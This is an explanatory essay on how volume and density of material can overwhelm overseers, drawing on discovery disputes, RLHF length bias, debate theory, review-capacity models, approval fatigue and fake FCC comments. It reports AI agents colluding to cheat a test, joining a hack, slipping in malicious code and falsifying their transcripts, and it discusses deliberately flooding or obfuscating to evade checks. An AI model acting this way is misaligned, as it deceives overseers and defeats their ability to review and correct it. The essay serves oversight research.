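Judges can punish a company that abuses discovery. In their motion, the news organisations ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, to tell the jury that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying, and to make OpenAI pay their legal fees for this part of the case. Penalties like these could harm a company far more than wasting its opponents' time helped it. But the motion came two and a half years into the lawsuit, after at least 14 other motions and 11 hearings, and few regulators or journalists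 could sustain a dispute for that long.

AI helps the recipient as well. A language model can read a million emails and suggest which ones a lawyer should read, so a document dump that would have overwhelmed a small law firm in 1990 might now delay it by a few days. But the developer has the same tools, along with staff who know what the files mean and may already have searched them. The news organisations' complaint about the sandbox is essentially that OpenAI could search the data far more easily than they could.

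Bulk alone is a risky way for a developer to hide something from a well-funded opponent in court. The developer has more to gain from delivering documents late or in a form that only its own engineers can use, and it can often give an innocent explanation for either. Bulk is more likely to work against an overseer who has a fixed deadline, a small staff and no judge to complain to. An outside evaluator with a week to examine a model before release is in that position, and depends on the developer for both the records and the tools to search them.

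## Could an AI system overload its own overseers?

An AI system could overload its overseers without anyone intending it. Its agents may do more than people can read about, or its training may have rewarded long, dense answers. It could also, in principle, produce a large volume of text to avoid a check. A 4,000-page trace would look much the same to an overseer in each case, and its length alone would not reveal the cause.

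### Agents that do more than people can review

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their human reviewers. This can happen without any agent intending it. Reviewers come to trust the automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills needed to catch a mistake. The operator may not notice any of this until a harmful action gets through.

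Adding agents also makes each case harder to follow. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to read claims, another to assess them and a third to arrange payment. If the wrong person is paid, a reviewer has to piece together the reasoning from three logs and the messages between the agents. Three agents form three pairs that could exchange messages, and 20 agents form 190. Reid and colleagues point out that harm sometimes arises from a combination of actions that each looked reasonable, with no single step to blame. A reviewer could then read every line without finding a mistake, so records can overload overseers by being hard to interpret as well as by being numerous.

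These mechanisms are familiar from older kinds of automation, so they probably affect people who supervise agents too, though there is less direct evidence of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early findings that people who use coding agents rely mostly on quick, intuitive judgement. It also argues that official guidance lists what overseers should be able to do but says little about whether they can realistically do it at every decision. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments have used artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems at work.

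### Training that rewards length

The way developers train a model can also make its answers longer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices and score new answers. They then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher.

People tended to rate longer answers more highly. This is often sensible, since a longer answer may be more complete, but a reward model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. The LLM then scores higher for writing more, even if the extra text adds nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues documenting that LLMs became wordier under RLHF and under a newer method that trains directly on people's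 choices without a separate reward model.

Other researchers responded by building reward models that separate length from quality and by correcting for length when they compared LLMs, but the bias has persisted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task better). It also reports that reward models that grade each step of an LLM's reasoning have a strong length bias, and that reasoning models tend to produce "stalling tokens", a newer kind of padding. This padding is a particular problem for overseers because it lengthens the traces they have to read.

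However, not all newer models prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLMs that grade other models' answers. Most preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five usually chose the complete version, as they should.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among five reward models that had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem. One, built on an older language model called DeBERTa, succeeded 84 percent of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from AllenAI, succeeded 81 percent of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56 percent when it was verbose.

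The researchers then tried to cancel the length signal inside each model. This worked well for the AllenAI model, which improved to 76 percent on verbose solutions and stayed at about 82 percent on concise ones. The DeBERTa model lost its preference for length, but it also lost its ability to choose correctly, scoring about 46 percent on both kinds.

Penalising length can have side effects too. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model while subtracting points in proportion to the length of its answers, at one setting 4 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty had neither side effect, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases of this kind and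 found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

A short report with unjustified confidence may be worse for an overseer than a padded one, because it gives less warning of what to check. But these studies measured answers to questions, not the records agents leave behind. A model trained to give long answers plausibly also writes long status reports, though the studies did not test this.

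### Dense messages persuade people and contain more errors

LLMs can also write densely because this persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs try to change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an LLM for about nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the LLM one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or provide facts and evidence. They measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

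The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The denser conversations were also less accurate. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. By a rough calculation, the number of inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to nine or ten. Someone checking the denser conversations would have had at least two and a half times as many claims to examine and over four times as many errors to find.

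The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one LLM to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They concluded that inaccuracy was probably a by-product of trying to say so much.

Selecting an LLM's replies only for persuasiveness can increase the number of claims they contain, even without an instruction to add more. In another experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had an LLM write at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available LLMs, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

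Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether volume explains AI's advantage over people. They recruited elite competitive debaters, who took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the LLMs wrote 294 words almost instantly. The LLMs were 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters, even after the debaters received coaching. When the researchers limited the LLMs to about the debaters' length and speed, the LLMs' claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters vanished.

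This is good evidence that volume matters, but the restriction changed both length and speed, so the result cannot show which mattered more. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the speaker had lied or made things up.

Chatbots may be making more checkable claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer chatbot the same persuasion instructions as the 2025 experiments and counted 2.01 such claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

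Auditors have advantages over these participants. They can stop reading, look things up and ask a colleague. They also often read reports instead of chatting, and in the 2025 experiments conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But an auditor without time to check anything is in a similar position to the participants. The 2026 experiments did not rule out the explanation that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A hurried auditor could make the same mistake with a safety report that lists 200 tests.

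### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The research closest to deliberate flooding concerns debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems defend different answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. The debaters break each claim into smaller ones and focus on one of them, until they reach something simple enough for the judge to check. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always lead the judge to the other side's mistake.

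In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the debate method in which people played the debaters, often on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, though neither knew where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, since 93 squared is more than 8,633. The debater therefore makes seven smaller claims: there is no factor from 2 to 14, none from 15 to 27, and so on up to 92. Six of these are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

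The honest debater can show that 8,633 is not prime without finding a factor. If it were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, and it doesn't. For a number this small, the debater could also find the factor 89 within a minute or two by trying each possible factor in turn. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can still run this kind of test quickly, but finding a factor can be practically impossible. The honest debater then knows that one of the smaller claims is false but cannot say which. If the judge picks one to examine, the dishonest debater can split it into seven more.

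Checking a few steps of a long argument barely helps the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that exactly one is wrong. The judge checks 20 at random and finds no mistake. A correct argument would always pass this check, but a flawed one would pass 98 percent of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is correct should rise only from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 0.98), or about 50.5 percent.

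Obfuscation dilutes a flaw within a single argument. This is harder to deal with than a document dump because even the debater who made the argument may not know where the flaw is. A company that buries a memo usually knows where it is, and a court can order the company to hand over its index.

Judges cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano showed honest arguments about physics that had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 30 steps and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74 percent. At 96 percent per step, it is 29 percent.

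Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime number example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof about primes are fairly easy to find, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. But they saw no similar way to tell honest from dishonest arguments on the physics questions they had studied.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges only the last one. The prover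 gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong, and the number of points depends on the size of the error.

In the prime number example, the estimator knows that one of seven claims is false but not which, so it gives each a 6 in 7 chance of being true. Suppose the prover doesn't know either. It picks a claim at random, says the probability is too low, and the judge can check that claim directly. Six times in seven the claim is true and the prover gains 1/7 of a point. One time in seven the claim is false and the prover loses 6/7 of a point. On average it gains nothing:

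6/7 × 1/7 − 1/7 × 6/7 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep any dishonest prover close to this result, on average, with not much more computing power than the prover has. The computing power the estimator needs rises steeply if the prover splits a claim into many parts at once. The proven limit for *q* parts includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about two million for seven parts and a billion for ten.

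The rules reward an honest prover only if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim it makes and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the smaller claims do not produce a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fairly small number.

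Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument with seven steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 7. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward shrinks as *ρ* grows. If the argument splits three times, the guarantee is 1/4⁴, or 1/256, when *ρ* is 4 and 1/7⁴, or 1/2,401, when *ρ* is 7. The estimator has to keep its errors smaller than this reward, which under the proven limit takes about 88 times as much computing power when *ρ* is 7 as when it is 4, other things being equal.

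If an argument is unstable, the rules err on the side of caution. The estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but it can also beat an honest one whose argument is unstable but correct. A regulator that followed the same principle would reject some safe AI systems because the case for their safety depended on too many steps all being right.

The two AI systems also need similar abilities. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving acknowledged that a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against. That is a serious limitation if overseers want to use an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

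In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the new rules solved the examples from 2020. Barnes also suggested, as reasons for optimism, that obfuscated arguments may be difficult to construct for most questions and that the honest debaters in the original tests might have done better by using several independent lines of evidence. Three new co-authors found an error in the first proof's definition of stability and corrected it in the July 2026 version. In their summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving said the biggest practical task was to design a way to train AI systems with these rules and see whether the theory's predictions hold.

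### What deliberate flooding would require

An AI system would need a motive, a model of its overseers and control over what they receive in order to flood them on purpose. It would have a motive only if it did better, by some standard it pursues, when the overseers missed something. A habit of writing long answers is not a motive, because a system with that habit would write at length whether or not it had anything to hide.

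Training could create such a motive by accident. If reviewers deduct points for every mistake they find, a system can score higher by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to find. In the debate experiments, the motive came from the rules, which required one side to defend a wrong answer.

A model of the reader would let the system predict how much the overseer will read and what they will skip. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments was a simple version, since it predicted how each reply would affect its reader. The LLM that wrote the replies did not need to make this prediction itself. Training a system on a busy reviewer's judgments could similarly favour long reports without the finished system understanding why they work. Such reports might prevent effective review, but it would be hard to call them deliberate.

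Agents have some control over what their overseers read, because they write their own reasoning, status reports and messages to other agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current designs let systems choose how to present their work. This control is incomplete because software around the agent can record its actions automatically, and an operator can limit the length of its reports. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues removed the LLMs' advantage over the coached debaters by limiting the length and speed of the LLMs' messages.

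None of the studies above found an AI system producing extra material to avoid a check, but most were not designed to look for this. Reid and colleagues were concerned with throughput, Hackenburg's teams told their LLMs to persuade, and the debaters in Barnes and Christiano's tests were people. Public incident records would not be a reliable guide either. Reid and colleagues point out that these records mostly cover harms that have already become public, and that companies worried about their reputation have reason not to report the subtler failures they find internally.

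## How much material can overseers examine?

Flooding works only if overseers run out of time. Its success therefore depends on their oversight bandwidth, which is the amount of material they can examine in a given period at the depth the task requires. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito sets out a simple model of this limit. Review is real only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the per-item load (the reviewer time needed to examine one item properly) and *C* is the reviewer time available.

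Suppose an office has ten reviewers who can each read for 30 hours a week, so *C* is 300 hours. If 100 reports arrive every week and each takes an hour and a half, the load is 150 hours, or half of capacity. If the load rose to 400 hours, the reviewers would have to leave a quarter of the reports unread or give each one only three-quarters of the time it needs.

The office might not notice this. Suppose it used to receive 1,000 reports a year, of which 50 contained a serious error, and its reviewers caught 40 of these. Then the number of reports doubles, as does the number with serious errors, and the hurried reviewers catch 40 out of 100. The office records as many catches as before, but missed errors have risen from 10 to 60.

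### When a growing load passes capacity

Total load is volume times load per item, so if volume grows by 15 percent a year and load per item by 13 percent, total load grows by about 30 percent a year.

Let *s* be capacity divided by load at the start, and *g* the annual growth of load. After *t* years the load is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large as it was. It reaches a fixed capacity when

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*

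and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

The office with ten reviewers has an *s* of 2. If its load grows by 30 percent a year, it runs out of capacity after ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years.

Naito argues that hiring gains little time and that slowing the growth of the workload gains more. The table compares the two for this office. In each row, either the starting staff is doubled or the growth rate is halved.

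| Staff at the start | Years until overload, at 30% growth | Annual growth of load | Years until overload, with 10 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 15% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 7.5% | 9.6 |
| 80 | 10.6 | 3.75% | 18.8 |

The first doubling of staff delays overload slightly more than the first halving of growth, but after that, halving growth delays it more. Each doubling of staff adds only 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double, whereas each halving of growth roughly doubles the time before overload. If growth stops, the overload never comes. This is why Naito proposes making submissions costlier for the people who send them.

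Gradual hiring is no better. If the office adds two reviewers a year, it can keep up with the load for about five and a half years, by which time it has 21 reviewers.

A surge leaves no time for either response. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. A jump of that size would overload any office with an *s* of 2.

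### When the result fails

The calculation changes if capacity compounds as well. If it grows by a fraction *h* each year, the time until overload becomes

*t* = ln(*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

With *h* at 20 percent, the office keeps up for 8.7 years instead of 2.6. With *h* at 30 percent or more, the load never exceeds its capacity. Hiring could hardly sustain such growth, since 20 percent a year would turn ten reviewers into 62 in a decade. AI readers might sustain it if they become faster and cheaper every year.

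Naito answers that whoever is accountable for a decision still has to check the AI reader's work. Suppose a report used to take an hour to review, and checking the AI's work on it takes at least five minutes. AI can then multiply capacity by at most 12. If the amount of material grows 30 percent a year, that delays the overload by nine and a half years, after which faster AI won't help further. Checking only a sample of the AI's conclusions removes this limit, but then nobody accountable has examined most of the items. That may be acceptable if the AI reader is reliable and nobody is trying to fool it.

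Naito restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patents, lawsuits and academic publishing. A hospital that uses AI for its own patients controls its caseload, so its staff may be able to keep up. An AI developer that reviews its own agents is in the same position in principle, because it decides how many to run. A regulator that must accept whatever companies and the public send is more like a patent office.

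Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and the growth rates are largely guesses. In a study of more than two million preprints, researchers who adopted large language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. But this was a one-off increase for each author, and converting it into Naito's range of 10 to 27 percent a year requires further assumptions. Naito acknowledges having no direct evidence of how fast per-item load is growing, although the long AI-written letters that courts and agencies now receive suggest it is growing in some places.

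Naito also ran a simulation that drew these values at random from assumed ranges. In the median case, institutions that relied only on hiring, training and better tools became overloaded in year five. This result reflects the assumptions rather than any real institution, so the model is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting when overload will occur.

### What reviewers do when they run short of time

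The model implies that reviewers with too little time will miss more. The best evidence comes from US patent examiners, who spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15 percent.

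The researchers followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided from 2002 to 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received better inventions. Examiners also reached each grade after different numbers of years, which let the researchers separate the effect of less time from that of experience.

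As a patent examiner's hours per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious, a kind of rejection that takes especially long to justify because it can require combining several earlier documents.

The additional patents were probably weaker. When US examiners had less time, the inventors who won US patents were less likely to also win patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar rules and spend more on each application. This is indirect evidence that the additional patents were invalid, but the pattern is hard to explain if the hurried examiners were simply approving good inventions faster.

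Frakes and Wasserman point out that US law pushes hurried examiners towards approving too much rather than rejecting too much, because an examiner who cannot give a reason to reject an application has to grant it. The effect of a time shortage on AI oversight would also depend on the default. If a developer can release a model unless an evaluator objects, a hurried evaluator will let more problems through. If the developer has to wait for approval, the same shortage is more likely to cause delays, at least until someone decides to clear the queue.

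Such shortages are partly a matter of budget. The same two researchers later estimated that more examination effort would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent research.

Academic reviewers may be coping with their workload by having AI write their reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It also cites a finding that about one in 20 papers accepted at two other computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. These figures don't show whether the reviewers were overworked or careless.

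### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents make smaller decisions than patent examiners, but far more of them. The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention caused by these repeated requests "approval fatigue."

Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

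A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that Anthropic's human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89 percent, and its performance did not decline during the session.

Anthropic used this comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in the result. A classifier can also catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall, including safe ones. Still, the human testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue was only part of the problem. Some of the commands may have been hard to recognise.

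The decline during a session suggests that capacity shrinks as requests accumulate, so it can't be treated as a fixed number of hours. Even 50 requests is very little material compared with a document dump. Unless the later commands were harder to spot, an agent that asked for permission too often could exhaust its supervisor within an afternoon, even if no one planned it.

People seem to be more selective about larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That is plausible, although users might reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they noticed a danger.

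### How METR read the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat. About 700 of them then took part in the hack of Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI gave METR's three investigators two main sets of records. One contained 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

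The 1,200 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 10,000 tokens in half an hour and needs 50 hours for a million. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, one person would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, to read them all. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and would cover only about 10,000 tokens per transcript. If the three investigators had spent their six days at OpenAI reading for ten hours a day, they would have covered 3.6 million tokens between them, which might be a single long transcript.

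They therefore gave most of the reading to AI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went through all the transcripts 12 times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The investigators read many of the messages, as well as passages from many transcripts, usually passages the AI had picked out. The AI's work used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript.

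METR judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams. The AI readers were a partial success by Herbert Simon's test, because they took in far more than they put out but often failed to highlight the most important findings.

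They also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had tried to slip harmful code into Hugging Face's files under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. The investigators checked what they could and expect that other errors remain.

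### What METR could not establish

METR and OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. By the end of it, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain roughly 30 percent of the agents' attack-related activity. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set on the third visit. They discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, all of which looked like small tests. An earlier AI search for deception had missed them.

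The investigation improved once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, because they could then trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They often could not do this with the smaller selection. An overseer who responds to a flood of material by asking for less may lose this kind of evidence.

Even with the larger set, METR could not rule out subtler falsifications or that agents had deleted messages from the board. It searched for attempts to deceive people and found only a few, fairly mild cases, but it could have missed more serious ones. It also could not rule out that its AI readers had deliberately misled it. It noticed no instance of this, but it was plausible because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the readers.

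Other questions went unanswered for reasons unrelated to the volume of material. For example, the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Ryan Greenblatt, the team's main transcript analyst, wrote on X that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents appears to be growing faster than the help that better AI provides. In Naito's terms, *g* is larger than *h* even with AI readers, so capacity will run out. This is an informed impression from one incident, and nobody measured either rate. Greenblatt also gave reasons to expect harder cases, such as that these agents reasoned in ordinary language and were not much more capable than people in general.

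### What this means for public bodies

A public AI safety institute would have more people than METR sent, but probably not enough to change the method. If it assigned 20 staff to read full-time, they could spend half an hour on each of the 1,200 transcripts and finish in less than a week. Reading a million tokens of each would take them 75 weeks. Even 200 full-time readers would need seven and a half weeks. An institute's total headcount would overstate the number of available readers, since many staff presumably test models, write guidance or run the organisation.

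Staff numbers matter more for checking what AI readers find. If an AI flags 2,000 passages and each takes 15 minutes to verify in context, checking them all takes 500 hours, or about four weeks for three people and three days for 20. A larger staff could also have read the three sets of search results that METR's investigators had too little time for.

The institute would then depend on whoever supplied the AI readers. OpenAI gave METR free computing credit and raised its maximum speed from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators said this was very helpful, but it meant that the company under investigation largely determined how much they could examine. A less cooperative company could have provided every document while keeping the original limit.

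The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but *Flow-by-Flow* points out that such rules do not specify how review capacity should keep pace with the material. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time and resources among the organisational factors that affect whether oversight works. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. An inspector who is legally required to review 1,200 transcripts but has only a week would be in that position.

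## Can flooding be recognised when it happens?

An overseer who suspects flooding has to establish that there is a surge, that somebody coordinated it or a machine wrote it, and that the sender meant to obstruct. A count often reveals a surge. Coordination is harder to show, and the best proof of intent is usually in the sender's records. All of these problems arose in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic the same.

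### How the fake net neutrality comments came to light

Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* reports 21.7 million comments in four months, compared with nearly four million in 2014, when the FCC last considered the subject.

A surge of that size is easy to notice, but official counts can be wrong. In 2026, news outlets reported 500,000 comments on a rule proposed by the White House budget office. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding, 2026) argued that the true number was probably closer to the 50,000 or so already posted. Anyone who attaches a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the site most US agencies use, can state how many people the comment represents, and the site adds that number to its total. The bloggers sent one comment claiming to represent 999,999 people on a different proposal,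 and that proposal's count rose from 310 to more than a million. Counting items also does not detect qualitative flooding.

The net neutrality comments had obvious signs of coordination. Only 6 percent were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within the same second. More than half of all the comments used an email address that was temporary or shared with at least one other comment.

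None of this proved fraud. The most common text, which appeared 2.8 million times, supported net neutrality and came from a form on a campaign website. An organisation that gathers signatures for a week and uploads them together will also produce thousands of comments in one second, and Pew saw nothing inherently sinister in bulk filing. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that most comments on US federal rules are part of organised campaigns. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the federal advisory agency ACUS, therefore treats large campaigns separately from "malattributed" comments, which carry the names of people who did not send them.

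The direct way to find comments sent in other people's names is to ask the supposed senders. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes a survey in which Startup Policy Lab contacted a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88 percent of those named on comments supporting repeal said they had not sent them, compared with 4 percent of those named on comments opposing it. People angry about a stolen name may be more likely to reply, but that should be true on both sides, so it can hardly explain such a large difference.

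A survey like this can detect stolen identities but not invented ones. More than 8 million comments used email addresses from services that delete accounts within hours, so a survey sent to those addresses later would have reached nobody.

The full scale emerged in 2021, when New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. One advertising firm claimed its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names, but it had copied about 1.4 million of those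 names from records stolen in a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

Outsiders first noticed that something was wrong because the net neutrality comments were repetitive. The data scientist Jeff Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates, though Fortune (2017) reports that he attributed many of these to legitimate campaigns. In a summary in the Benton Institute's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked*, he wrote that he could identify at least 1.3 million fakes from the text, all supporting repeal. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2021), the scheme was discovered because it was "relatively crude".

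### When no two comments match

Some senders had already tried to hide the repetition in 2017. No two of the 86,237 comments that arrived in one second on 24 May were identical. But one called President Obama's policy "a betrayal of net neutrality" and another called it "a betrayal of the open Internet", and the sentences around these phrases followed the same pattern. Software that compares wording can still group such comments.

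This software compares wording, so it finds much less to match when an LLM writes each comment from scratch. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warned in 2023 that more varied comments would strain agencies' tools, and that this might appeal to advocates who wanted to slow a rule down. Newer software could group comments by argument instead, but people who sincerely agree also make the same arguments, especially if they have read the same leaflet.

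The remaining signals come from how the comments arrived and who they claim to be from. Timing is the easiest to disguise. When Brookings wrote, Regulations.gov limited automated submissions to 50 a minute or 500 an hour, so 20,000 comments would take at least 40 hours. Over a 60-day comment period, a sender could avoid a burst by submitting one comment every four minutes, day and night.

Shared accounts and addresses are more useful signs of flooding because creating thousands of separate ones takes time or money. Researchers likewise identified China's 50c accounts by how they behaved. But an agency can only use the records it collects. Pew could confirm that the FCC's procedure for verifying email addresses was used for just 3 percent of comments, and 7,513 comments gave the address example@example.com.

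Asking supposed senders whether they sent a message doesn't depend on the text, so better AI writing does not weaken this check. But few people reply, as Southern California's air agency found.

### How well detectors recognise AI text

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a given text. Good detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested whether several detectors could wrongly flag no more than 0.5 percent of human texts. Only the commercial detector Pangram met this limit without becoming less accurate. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19.

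All three detectors also caught nearly every passage that an LLM had written from a short, plain prompt. When Epoch gave the LLMs five samples of an author's work and asked for something in the same style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of passages overall and 24 to 29 percent of the scientific ones.

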